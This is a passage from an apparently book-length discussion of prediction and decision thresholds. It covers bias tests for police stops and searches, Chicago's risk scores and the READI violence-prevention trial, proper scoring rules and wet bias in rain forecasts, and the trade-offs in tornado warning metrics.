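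*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a reply to Harcourt, argues that profiling is always efficient if police implement it properly. Using it properly to prevent crime would require knowing how each group responds to policing, and Harcourt points out in *Against Prediction* that data on police searches don't measure this. The missing data also weaken his own claim that profiling increases crime in practice. Peter Moskos, a professor who studies policing, called Harcourt's argument intriguing, "but more as theory than as practice".

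### Stops for weapons in New York

New York City police recorded 2.9 million street stops between 2008 and 2012. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, studied the 760,502 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon. For each stop, they estimated the chance of finding a weapon, given what the officer could have known beforehand.

The model was a logistic regression trained on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010. It used the officer's stated reasons for the stop, the time and place, the person's age, build, sex and race, and the previous year's hit rate nearby. On 288,158 stops from the next two years, its predictions were well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.83.

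Officers found a weapon in about 3 per cent of these later stops. In 43 per cent of them, the predicted chance of finding one had been below 1 per cent. The 6 per cent of stops with the highest predicted chance produced half the weapons, and the top 58 per cent produced nine-tenths. In the remaining 42 per cent, about 121,000 stops, officers therefore found roughly one weapon per 140 stops. Most of the weapons were knives. Over the whole five years, officers found a gun in about one stop in 235.

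Officers could get most of this improvement without a computer. Goel and colleagues gave three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for sights or sounds of criminal activity, and set a minimum total for a stop in each area. This rule would have found half the weapons with 8 per cent of the stops. Vaguer reasons such as "furtive movements" added nothing. Both the rule and the model apply only to people whom officers would have stopped anyway, because the data include nobody else.

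The hit rate was 2.5 per cent for Black people and 11 per cent for white people. Much of that gap came from where the stops took place, since officers made many stops on little evidence in high-crime areas, especially in public housing. But the model predicted a hit rate of 3.8 per cent for white people stopped in the same circumstances as the Black people, so officers seem to have stopped Black people on weaker evidence.

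Police could reply that frequent stops discourage people from carrying weapons, so a stop that finds nothing may still do some good. Goel and colleagues accept that this is plausible, but answer that the officers gave suspicion of a weapon as their reason, and that an effective tactic can still be illegal. American law generally forbids random searches, even if they deter crime, and requires "reasonable suspicion" for a street stop. A department therefore cannot stop people merely because searching their group deters crime. This legal answer does not settle how many more people would carry weapons if police made only the 6 per cent of stops most likely to find one.

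### Searches on Texas highways

The Maryland test compares average hit rates, which can hide a low hit rate among the least suspicious drivers searched. Suppose officers require much less suspicion to search Black drivers than white drivers. The average hit rates could still match if some of the Black drivers searched were obvious suspects. To tell whether officers would miss much contraband by searching one group less, researchers need the hit rate of the searches that officers would drop.

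Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, analysed 5.0 million speeding stops by the Texas Highway Patrol between 2009 and 2015. Troopers searched 2.2 per cent of the Black drivers they stopped, 1.2 per cent of the Hispanic drivers and 0.8 per cent of the white drivers. They found contraband in 33 per cent of the searches of Black drivers, 25 per cent of those of Hispanic drivers and 37 per cent of those of white drivers.

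Which trooper stops a speeding driver on a given stretch of road at a given time is largely a matter of chance, and some troopers search far more than others. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, so their hit rates were about the same. If troopers had searched the most suspicious drivers first, those who searched more would have had lower hit rates. Comparisons of the same driver in different stops, and of stops on either side of the borders between patrol areas, gave similar results. Among the drivers they were willing to search, troopers seemed unable to tell who was more likely to be carrying contraband.

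Feigenberg and Miller then estimated what would happen if every trooper searched all three groups at the overall rate of 1.1 per cent. Searches of Black drivers would fall by half, and the overall hit rate would rise slightly, from 35.1 to 35.9 per cent. Other versions of the calculation gave gains of between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points, the smallest of which could be due to chance. Equal search rates would therefore not reduce the contraband found, provided that troopers changed their behaviour as instructed.

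The estimate assumes that drivers would not change their behaviour either. Feigenberg and Miller tested this using a well-publicised operation in 2014 that moved many troopers to the Mexican border. Searches there rose dramatically, but the share that turned up contraband hardly changed. Drivers also seemed no less likely to carry contraband in areas where troopers searched more. These tests cover only modest differences in search rates, and a much larger change might have more effect.

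If drivers respond so little, moving searches between groups in Texas would barely change crime, and neither outcome in the example of Groups A and B would follow. The searches would then have to be justified by what they find. Of every 100 searches, about 31 found contraband, and about 7 of those led to an arrest. Nearly half of the finds were items such as drug paraphernalia and open containers of alcohol, and under 4 per cent were weapons.

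Troopers relied too heavily on signs of low income as well as on race. Feigenberg and Miller (2024), in *Class Disparities and Discrimination in Traffic Stops and Searches*, followed drivers whom troopers had stopped in more than one vehicle. Troopers were more likely to search the same person in a vehicle that suggested a low income, and they would have found more contraband without this profiling.

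### Fewer frisks in 16 cities

Newer evidence suggests that officers on foot may be better than highway troopers at judging whom to search, at least when they are looking for guns. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, collected data on more than 8 million stops in 16 large US cities from 2019 to 2023. Frisks of pedestrians fell by about 45 per cent on average. The share of frisks that found a gun rose in almost every city, as expected if officers first gave up the frisks least likely to find one. The share that found contraband of any kind, mostly drugs, changed little in many cities.

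Abrams and Goonetilleke note that the law allows a frisk only when an officer suspects that someone is armed, so officers may find drugs more or less by accident. Their data cannot show why hit rates changed, and the gun hit rate could also have risen because more Americans bought guns during the pandemic. Even so, officers found guns in fewer than 10 per cent of frisks in every city. Stop rates also varied enormously between cities and did not follow crime rates.

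The choice of what counts as a hit can change the result of a bias test. In Washington, 19 per cent of frisks of Black pedestrians and 17 per cent of frisks of white pedestrians found contraband. For guns alone, the figures were 10 and 5 per cent. The test that Knowles and colleagues used in Maryland would suggest that officers treated the two groups much alike if all contraband counts, but that they frisked white pedestrians on weaker evidence if only guns count.

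### The burden on people who carry nothing

Neither the hit rate nor the amount of crime measures the burden on the people police search. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2019) counted 73,055 reported stops of innocent people in New York between 2014 and 2017, after the city had sharply cut back on stops. Officers frisked the person in 64 per cent of these stops (about 46,800) and used force in 24 per cent (about 17,500). The true numbers may be higher, because a later audit of body-camera footage, cited by Abrams and Goonetilleke, estimated that city records undercounted stops by about 40 per cent.

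These are counts, and an objective also needs a weight for each search. Let S be the burden of one search on the person, V the value of finding a weapon and H the harm done by one person who carries one. If p is the chance that the search finds a weapon and d is the number of carriers it deters, the search is worth its burden when

p × V + d × H > S.

A department that maximises its hit rate considers only p, but minimising crime depends mainly on d. If deterrence is negligible, the rule becomes p > S/V, a threshold like the one for parole. Under this rule, a department that stops people with a 1 per cent chance of having a weapon values finding one weapon at least as much as avoiding 100 stops. Officials may find it easier to say how many people they would stop to find one knife than to put a price on a frisk.

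The burden of a search would be hard to price fairly in dollars. Asking people what they would pay to avoid one would give low figures in poor neighbourhoods, as a similar method did for New York's jail stays. The burden may also grow when police single out one group. Persico considers the stigma of being searched, and *Minority Report* (2011), Harcourt's short restatement of his argument, warns of severe harm to the jobs and family lives of people in a profiled group.

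Capping the number of searches avoids having to put a value on the harm each one does. The legal standard of reasonable suspicion already works as a rough minimum for p, the probability that a search finds contraband, although courts have not set a figure. In New York, a minimum of 1 per cent would have prevented 43 per cent of the stops for suspected weapon possession in 2011 and 2012 and missed only about a tenth of the weapons.

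A department could also limit how unequally fruitless searches fall on different racial groups. For every 1,000 stops in each group, Texas troopers searched and found nothing on about 15 Black drivers, 9 Hispanic drivers and 5 white drivers. Among drivers who still had no arrest record when the study ended, troopers were about three times as likely to search Black drivers as white ones. Feigenberg and Miller estimate that equal search rates would lead to about 7 fruitless searches per 1,000 stops in each group, raising the number for white drivers and roughly halving it for Black drivers.

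## Chicago's predictions of who will shoot or be shot

Chicago's police department and a group of local charities have both used police records to predict who will be involved in a shooting. The police passed their predictions to officers, while the charities offered men at high risk a job and therapy.

### A list without instructions

In March 2013 the police department sent its district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the model behind the list and tests what the list achieved. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model to estimate a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It used only the number of homicide victims who had been arrested with that person and the number who had been arrested with one of his fellow arrestees. Police staff then changed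 some of the names based on police intelligence.

Commanders had to explain their use of the list at regular meetings, but headquarters gave them no specific instructions. In 33 of the 48 presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on the list, either by visiting them at home or when they happened to see them. In one of the 22 districts, the commander and a charity worker visited people to warn them of their risk.

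The department would not choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with people who were not on it but had at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group to match the listed people in age, race, arrest history and, as far as possible, risk score. Over the next year, the listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate is based on only nine arrested people from the list and five from the matched group.

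Saunders and colleagues think the list is more likely to have helped police make arrests than to have provoked more shootings. The department told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, although the model had estimated who might be killed. Many victims are also offenders, but the model did not distinguish people who threatened others from people in danger because of people they knew.

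Better instructions could not have made this list very effective, because three of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the following year were on it. People on the list were killed at a rate of 0.7 per cent, more than 200 times the rate for residents with no criminal record, yet perfect protection for all of them would have prevented only three killings. The city's homicides fell by about four a month when the list came in, but the decline had already begun. Saunders and colleagues found similar falls when they reran the analysis with false start dates up to six months earlier.

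### A score for everyone arrested

According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), later versions of the system predicted whether someone would be a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, which covered 399,412 people by July 2018. Someone arrested for speeding could have a score, but the department could not score a shooting victim who had never been arrested, because it had no identification number for him.

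The scores counted arrests whether or not a conviction followed. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect new arrests, and people who had stayed out of trouble remained on file. Some officers also misunderstood the scores. About 16 per cent of people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one commander guessed 95 per cent, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were.

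The same score could lead to help or to punishment. Police could use it to decide whom to visit with an offer of social services, but anyone they visited might face harsher charges if arrested again. Commanders could also use it as one of ten criteria for choosing people for tougher prosecution. One cut-off could not suit both uses, as in Louisiana, where a treatment tool was used to bar people from parole.

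All sworn officers could see the scores. The scores also reached prosecutors and the county sheriff, although senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. Neither the department nor its outside evaluators tested versions two to five of the model that produced the scores. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants. Three months earlier, it still had no copy of the model.

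### Predicting who will be shot

Arrests, which depend on police decisions, are an especially poor label for shootings. In the first half of the 2010s, fewer than 10 per cent of non-fatal shootings and under half of homicides in Chicago led to an arrest. Nobody can check whether predictions of these arrests are biased, because no record shows who was responsible for the shootings that led to no arrest.

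Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, therefore predicted who would be shot. Police records of victims are much more complete because most people with a gunshot wound go to hospital, and Illinois law requires hospitals to report these wounds to the police. In surveys, almost all jail inmates who had been shot said they had sought medical care.

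The inputs still include arrests. Suppose officers arrest members of one group twice as often for the same conduct. A model trained on an accurate record of victims can learn that an arrest is weaker evidence of danger in that group, provided it has information that distinguishes the groups. Leaving race out of the inputs hardly changed the results, probably because other facts, such as the police beat where someone lives, carry much of the same information.

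The model covers people with at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the previous 50 months. It uses 1,411 facts about each person, including the arrests and injuries of people connected to them through past incidents. It builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Heller and colleagues trained it on earlier years and tested it on the 18 months from April 2018.

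| Group | People | Shot within 18 months | Share of the group shot | Share of the city's victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with the highest predicted risk | 500 | 83 | 16.6% | 2% |
| 4,244 with the highest predicted risk | 4,244 | 486 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Everyone with a prediction | 327,181 | 2,827 | 0.9% | 67% |
| All Chicago residents | about 2.7 million | 4,244 | 0.2% | 100% |

The 500 people ranked highest were 106 times as likely to be shot as the average resident, but 417 of them were not shot, and 98 per cent of the city's victims were outside the group. The model could not rate a third of the victims because they had had too little recent contact with the police.

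The predictions were well calibrated across racial groups. The model gave Black people an average risk about 2.2 times as high as other people's, which matched the difference in actual shootings. It slightly overstated the risk of the Hispanic people it ranked highest. The model produced risk scores for 78 per cent of the Black men who were shot, but for no more than half of the victims in any other group. A programme for the 4,244 people ranked highest would therefore serve mostly young Black men and almost no women. Heller and colleagues also warn that a calibrated model can still rank individuals wrongly, for instance if police make more arrests in some Black neighbourhoods than in others for reasons that the data do not show.

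A simple model can achieve most of this accuracy. An ordinary linear regression using ten facts about each person found 419 victims among the 4,244 people it ranked highest, compared with 486 for the full model.

The police list's builders reported a figure higher than 16.6 per cent: 29 per cent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But their figure counts people arrested for shootings as well as victims. If officers search the list for suspects, some of those arrests may happen because of the list, and each one makes the model look more accurate. Counting only victims would avoid this problem.

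Heller and colleagues use their predictions to work out how much a preventive programme could be worth. They value the harm of a gunshot injury at $2.3 million. If a programme halved the risk of the top 500, the value for each person would be

0.166 × 0.5 × $2.3 million = $190,900.

A programme that costs less than this would pay for itself, but the one-half figure is an assumption. The researchers argue against giving these predictions to the police, because a high risk of being shot is not evidence that a person will shoot anyone.

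### Jobs and therapy in place of patrols

READI Chicago (the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative) started in 2017 in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. Charities offered men nearly 30 hours a week of paid work for up to 18 months, starting with jobs such as cleaning parks. The men also attended group cognitive behavioural therapy, which taught them to notice and question the thoughts that lead to violence. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 2,456 men were randomly assigned to be offered a place or not.

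Some of the men had high scores from a model, some were chosen by outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods, and a smaller number were leaving jail or on parole. The model was closely related to the one that predicts who will be shot, but it counted both victims of violent gun crime and people arrested for it, much like the later police scores. But nobody gave these men's names to the police.

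Both the model and the outreach workers identified men in great danger. The men had been arrested 17 times on average before the trial, and 35 per cent had been shot. Among men who were not offered a place in the programme, there were 11 shootings or killings for every 100 men over the next 20 months. Of those who were offered a place, 55 per cent started the programme.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was an index that put three measures of serious violence on a common scale and weighted them equally. Men offered the programme scored 0.027 standard deviations lower than men who were not. Almost all of any effect must come from the 55 per cent who started, so the researchers in effect divided by that share, which gave a fall of 0.049 standard deviations for participants. This fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

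The table breaks the index into its parts. The p-values allow for the fact that the researchers tested three outcomes.

| Outcome over 20 months | Change per 100 participants | Relative change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 2.2 fewer | down 65% | 0.13 |
| Times shot or killed | 1.3 fewer | down 12% | 0.8 |
| Arrests for other serious violent crime | 0.6 more | up 11% | 0.7 |

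About 675 men took part, so the 65 per cent fall amounts to roughly 15 arrests. Because the trial was randomised, gaps in the arrest records should not bias the comparison unless the programme changed a shooter's chance of being caught. The gaps do make the estimate less precise. The number of times men were shot is better recorded, and it fell much less.

### Who responded

Among men chosen by outreach workers, participants had 79 per cent fewer arrests for shootings and homicides (adjusted p = 0.03) and were shot or killed 43 per cent less often (adjusted p = 0.08). The researchers found no clear effect among men chosen by the model, but the trial could have missed a real one because only 37 per cent of these men started, compared with 78 per cent of the outreach workers' choices. Outreach workers could not find many of the men the model had picked.

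The model predicted that 14 per cent of the men it chose would be involved in gun violence, against 9 per cent of those the outreach workers chose. But among men not offered a place, the two groups were involved at similar rates. Outreach workers evidently knew about dangers that police records missed. They also looked for men who seemed ready to change, although this alone does not explain the results. The falls in violence came almost entirely from the quarter of the outreach workers' choices whom the model also rated above the median for risk.

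Neither the model nor the outreach workers alone identified the men who would respond, but the two together seem to have come closer. Bhatt and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the groups are small and they cannot explain why the combination worked.

### Putting a price on a shooting

In another planned analysis, Bhatt and colleagues weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society. By this measure, READI saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, about half the cost of crime among comparable men who were not offered the programme. These estimates are unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.03 for the lower and 0.02 for the higher). The programme cost about $52,000 per participant, so the savings were between 3.5 and 18 times the cost.

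Both ends of the range are based on the same men and the same police records. The lower figure uses cautious estimates of what each crime costs and counts only recorded crimes. The higher figure uses what people say they would pay to avoid a crime, and adds an estimate of the crimes missing from the records. If police solve one homicide in four, for example, it counts each homicide arrest as four homicides.

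The equal-weight index also implicitly values crimes against one another. It counts a fall in robbery and assault arrests as much as an equal fall in shootings, measured in standard deviations. Few people would agree with that weighting, and the cost-weighted result is stronger because the biggest falls were in the costliest crimes.

For every 100 participants, READI cost $5.2 million and, on the central estimates, there were 3.5 fewer shooting arrests and victims combined. By a rough calculation, the programme breaks even if preventing each of these is worth about $1.5 million, less than the $2.3 million that Heller and colleagues use for one injury. If only the 1.3 fewer victims count, preventing each one has to be worth $4 million. New York's bail researchers could avoid putting a price on crime by comparing policies that led to the same amount of it, but a city deciding whether to pay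 for READI has to choose a figure.

### A null result beside a large one

Researchers name a main outcome in advance so that they can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards. Judged by its main outcome, the trial did not establish that READI reduces serious violence. The cost-weighted analysis was also planned in advance, which counts in its favour, but its p-values aren't adjusted for the other tests in the study. The size of the effect is also doubtful because the events were rare, and estimates that stand out in such data tend to be larger than the true effects.

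A null result also does not prove that the programme had no effect, and a city may reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would accept. If the true saving were a third of the lower estimate, it would be about $61,000 per participant, which would still cover the cost. That is a good reason to run the programme again with places assigned at random, but a weaker reason to promise a city fewer shootings.

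The National League of Cities, which represents American local governments, tells its members that READI led to "some participants experiencing 79 percent fewer shooting or homicide arrests". That is accurate for the participants whom outreach workers chose, but a reader would not guess that the main outcome showed no clear change.

Similar programmes have had mixed results. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* (2026) reviews a Chicago outreach programme whose participants were no less likely to be shot, although those who finished it were 73 per cent less likely to be arrested for a violent crime. This resembles the READI results, but men who finish a programme may differ from those who drop out. The READI trial avoids that problem because its offers were random. An evaluation of Baltimore's Safe Streets programme found no lasting fall in killings or non-fatal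 shootings in the neighbourhoods it served.

Most programmes also record too little about the people they serve. *Community violence intervention* (2026) found 17 evaluations that recorded participants' past exposure to gun violence. Only READI and five other programmes explicitly recorded whether participants used guns. Without such records, a city whose programme fails to reduce shootings cannot tell whether the help didn't work or went to people who were unlikely to be involved in one.

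Bhatt and colleagues measured outcomes over 20 months, allowing about two months to find each man and 18 months in which he could work. They also planned a 40-month analysis to test whether any benefit outlasts the job. A lasting fall in shootings would make each place in the program more valuable at no extra cost, but a rebound after the pay stopped would reduce the savings.

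## Rain probabilities and tornado warnings: accurate forecasts and useful ones

Unlike a police patrol or Chicago's job programme, a rain forecast cannot change the event being predicted. It affects only what people do, such as carrying an umbrella or laying sandbags, so forecasters can check every forecast against the weather however people respond.

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three meanings of "good forecast". Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecasts and the weather that followed. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecasts. A consistent forecast can be inaccurate if the forecaster knows very little, and an accurate forecast has no value to someone who would do the same thing regardless. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes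 Murphy's complaint that leaving uncertainty out of a forecast is "an extreme form of inconsistency", since a forecaster who announces "rain tomorrow" is rarely certain of it.

### Scores that reward honesty

A weather service cannot see what its forecasters believe, but a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, makes honesty their best strategy. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, use the broader term "proper" for any rule under which no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, though some may do equally well.

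To see why the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and announces q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term of the last line depends only on how uncertain the weather is, so the forecaster cannot change it. The second is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent expects a penalty of 0.21 for announcing 30 per cent, 0.25 for announcing 50 per cent and 0.30 for announcing zero.

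Without the squares, the rule rewards dishonesty. If the penalty is simply the gap between the forecast and the outcome, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

When p is below 50 per cent, the expected penalty rises with q, so the best announcement is zero. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent expects a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 30 per cent and 0.30 for announcing zero. When p is above 50 per cent, the best announcement is 100 per cent.

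The percentage of correct forecasts has a similar flaw. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95 per cent of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). But tornadoes, like murder charges in Philadelphia, are so rare that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" could have done as well.

*Properization* (2018) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a bad scoring rule can be repaired. The scorer takes the announced probability, works out which announcement would score best under the old rule if that probability were the forecaster's true belief, and scores that announcement instead. Forecasters then gain nothing by making the adjustment themselves. The repaired rule may still not be strictly proper, because it can give different forecasts the same score. If the penalty is the absolute difference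 between the probability and the outcome, for example, the scorer would treat both 10 per cent and 30 per cent as forecasts of no rain.

### A 20 per cent chance that meant 5 per cent

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) tested whether it rained as often as a leading American forecaster predicted. From November 2004 to January 2006, Bickel and Kim recorded the channel's online forecasts every day for 42 places and compared them with rainfall at nearby weather stations. When the channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5 per cent of the time. Of the 17,338 same-day forecasts, 4,930 were for 20 per cent. Same-day forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were well calibrated.

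Bickel and Kim suspected the software. The channel's forecasters edited descriptions, not the probabilities themselves. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, a program made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that fitted the new words. Any chance up to 29 per cent counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated all low chances as nearly the same.

The writer Nate Silver gave a commercial reason in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. According to Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us*, he found that viewers forgive a forecast of rain on a day that turns out fine, but if it rains unexpectedly "they curse the weatherman for ruining their picnic". Viewers also tend to ignore a 10 per cent chance, so the channel raised it to 20. Forecasters call this exaggeration wet bias. Silver quotes Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the channel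 who had helped Bickel and Kim with their study, as saying that an unbiased forecast would put the company in trouble. Both explanations may be true.

Silver's explanation implies that the channel treats unexpected rain as a worse error than unexpected dry weather. If it multiplies the Brier penalty by w on rainy days, its best forecast when the chance of rain is p is wp/(wp + 1 − p), the same formula as for the X-ray models trained with extra weight on pneumonia. A weight of about 4.3 turns a 5.5 per cent chance into 20 per cent. But the same weight would turn a 50 per cent chance into 81 per cent, and the channel did not exaggerate in the middle of the range. It seems to have changed the number only where viewers might mistake a small chance for none.

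The channel also adjusted its longer-range forecasts. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, report that it avoided 50 per cent because it thought people would read that as "we don't know". In most of the country, 50 per cent is more than twice the usual chance of rain, so it tells people a lot. The channel's most common forecast for eight days ahead was 60 per cent, and its forecasts at that range were worse than giving the average chance of rain every day.

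This second study covered nearly 13 million forecasts from three providers at 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. By then the channel overstated the next day's chance of rain by only about 3 percentage points on average in the colder half of the year and by less than 1 point in the warmer half. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low on average. The government's National Weather Service had higher-quality forecasts. In the colder months, the Brier score of its next-day forecasts was 47 per cent lower than that of forecasting the average chance every day, while the channel's was 42 per cent lower. The Weather Service's forecasts for western states were made less far in advance, which gave it a slight advantage there, but it also did better in the Northeast, where the two covered the same hours.

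### The cost of acting and the loss from not acting

Murphy's third sense, value, depends on the user. The standard way to calculate it is the cost-loss model, in which a user either pays a cost C to take a precaution or does nothing and suffers a loss L if the bad weather comes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gives the example of a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate people. To use the model, the governor must put a number on a loss that includes human suffering.

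The Hand formula gives the threshold, with the precaution as the burden. If p is the chance of the bad weather, the user should act when

p > C/L.

Suppose sandbags cost a householder $2,000 and would prevent $50,000 of flood damage. They are worth buying if the probability of a flood is above a threshold of 2,000/50,000, or 4 per cent. The formula based on the costs of the two errors gives the same answer. If the householder buys sandbags and no flood comes, the $2,000 is wasted. A flood without sandbags causes $50,000 of preventable damage, but the householder would have spent $2,000 even with perfect foresight, so the error costs $48,000. The threshold is therefore 2,000/(2,000 + 48,000), or 4 per cent. If the sandbags prevented only half the damage, the threshold would double to 8 per cent.

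The next table shows three invented users on the same street who all hear that the chance of a flood is 20 per cent.

| User and precaution | Cost of precaution | Loss it prevents | Threshold | Average loss from doing nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder lays sandbags | $2,000 | $50,000 | 4% | $10,000 | Act |
| Shopkeeper moves stock upstairs | $3,000 | $10,000 | 30% | $2,000 | Wait |
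| Factory shuts down for the day | $60,000 | $100,000 | 60% | $20,000 | Wait |

A town that issues a single flood warning has to pick one threshold for all three users. If it warns at 4 per cent, a factory that acts on the warning on this day spends $60,000 to avoid an average loss of $20,000. If it warns at 60 per cent, the householder gets no warning and is $8,000 worse off on average. No threshold in between suits everybody either. If the town publishes the probability instead, each user who knows roughly what their own threshold is can apply it.

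Wet bias defeats this arrangement. A user with a threshold of 10 per cent would have taken a precaution whenever The Weather Channel announced a 20 per cent chance of rain, although the real chance was about 5 per cent. By exaggerating, the channel in effect made the decision for its viewers, and those who had already allowed for the consequences of a wrong decision counted them twice.

The cost-loss model can also be used to score forecasts. Dawid and Musio show that virtually any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule, in which the forecaster's penalty is whatever a user loses by acting on the forecast. The householder's forecaster would be charged $2,000 for any forecast above 4 per cent, and $50,000 for a lower one if a flood came. The forecaster can never lower the expected charge by lying. The rule is not strictly proper, though, because it treats 5 per cent and 95 per cent alike.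 A forecaster who satisfied the householder might therefore be useless to the factory.

### Targets for tornado warnings

A tornado can leave people only minutes to reach shelter, and the National Weather Service issues a yes-or-no warning. Schoor, Gibbs and Camp (2018), in *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, explain that a 1993 law on government performance has shaped how the service judges these warnings, with targets for three measures. The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that had a warning. The false alarm ratio, which differs from a risk score's false positive rate, is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. The lead time is the minutes between the warning and the tornado.

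Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, recalculated the measures for 1986 to 2016 because the official definitions had changed and some of them were misleading. Until October 2007, a warning counted as a detection even if forecasters issued it after the tornado had formed, so a service could have scored 100 per cent for detection without ever warning anyone in advance.

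The official lead time counted every tornado without an advance warning as zero minutes, so it depended on both how early warnings came and what share of tornadoes had one. Brooks and Correia found that when forecasters warned in advance, the lead time averaged 18.8 minutes between 1986 and 2011, with no significant trend. Over the same period, the share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from 26 to 70 per cent. At a constant 18.8 minutes, that increase alone would raise the official lead time from about 5 minutes to about 13, even though advance warnings came no earlier on average.

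Then the figures changed abruptly.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the tornado | 70% | 63% | 47% | 50% |
| Warning only after it formed | 9% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| No warning at all | 21% | 26% | 41% | 36% |

The average lead time of advance warnings also fell, to 15.6 minutes in 2012–16. One cause was that forecasters began to issue warnings that lasted about 30 minutes instead of 45. According to Brooks and Correia, the more important cause was that forecasters began to require more evidence before warning. In the spring of 2011 tornadoes had devastated several places, especially Joplin, Missouri, and official reports afterwards called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia infer the change in threshold because detections and false alarms fell together, as they do when forecasters with the same skill warn less readily. Warnings of severe thunderstorms,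 which had attracted no such criticism, hardly changed in 2012.

In effect, the service had moved its threshold, but Brooks and Correia knew of no research that estimated how much harm missed tornadoes and false alarms do. The trade-off can be roughly calculated. In 2008–11 forecasters gave advance warning of about 66 per cent of tornadoes, and about 75 per cent of warnings were false alarms. By 2013–16 they gave advance warning of 51 per cent. Brooks and Correia's model suggests that the detection rate changes about twice as much as the false alarm ratio in this range, so a 15-point fall in detection would lower the ratio to about 68 per cent. Assuming one warning per tornado, that means about 150 more tornadoes without advance warning and about 900 fewer false alarms for every 1,000 tornadoes. The change was worthwhile if a missed tornado is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

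Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes, which makes the trade-off look less bad. Forecasters had been giving advance warning of about 90 per cent of tornadoes rated 3 on the six-step damage scale (0 to 5), compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those rated 0 or 1, and detection fell most for the weakest. The shorter lead time may not have mattered much either. Brooks and Correia cite research by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, which found that warnings reduce deaths up to a lead time of about 15 minutes, with little or no gain after that. In a survey, members of the public had asked for slightly more than half an hour.

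False alarms may also lead to deaths, if they teach people to ignore warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. They estimated that raising the ratio by one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, increases expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. This is a statistical association, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the model missed. Later research on responses to false alarms has been mixed. Residents of counties with more false alarms seem less likely to act on a warning, although the actual ratio doesn't predict how many false alarms they think there have been. If Simmons and Sutter are right, the harm from a false alarm includes some of the deaths in later tornadoes, which makes the change after 2011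 easier to defend.

The official measures of tornado warnings don't distinguish a tornado that breaks branches from one that flattens a town, as Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*. Since October 2007 the National Weather Service has calculated detection as the share of each tornado's minutes that a warning covered, averaged over all tornadoes. Missing a tornado that lasts one minute therefore lowers the score twice as much as missing half of one that lasts 20 minutes. Brooks and Correia recommend setting the targets for detection and false alarms together, and tracking skill separately from the threshold for issuing a warning.

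### Judging forecasters only by disasters

A service could meet a target for detection alone by warning everyone all the time, because the measure covers only the occasions when a tornado came. The public, too, often judges forecasters only on the occasions when disaster struck. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors tried six scientists and a government official for failing to warn the public. A court sentenced all seven to six years in prison in 2012. The scientists won their appeal, and Italy's Supreme Court confirmed their acquittal in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official.

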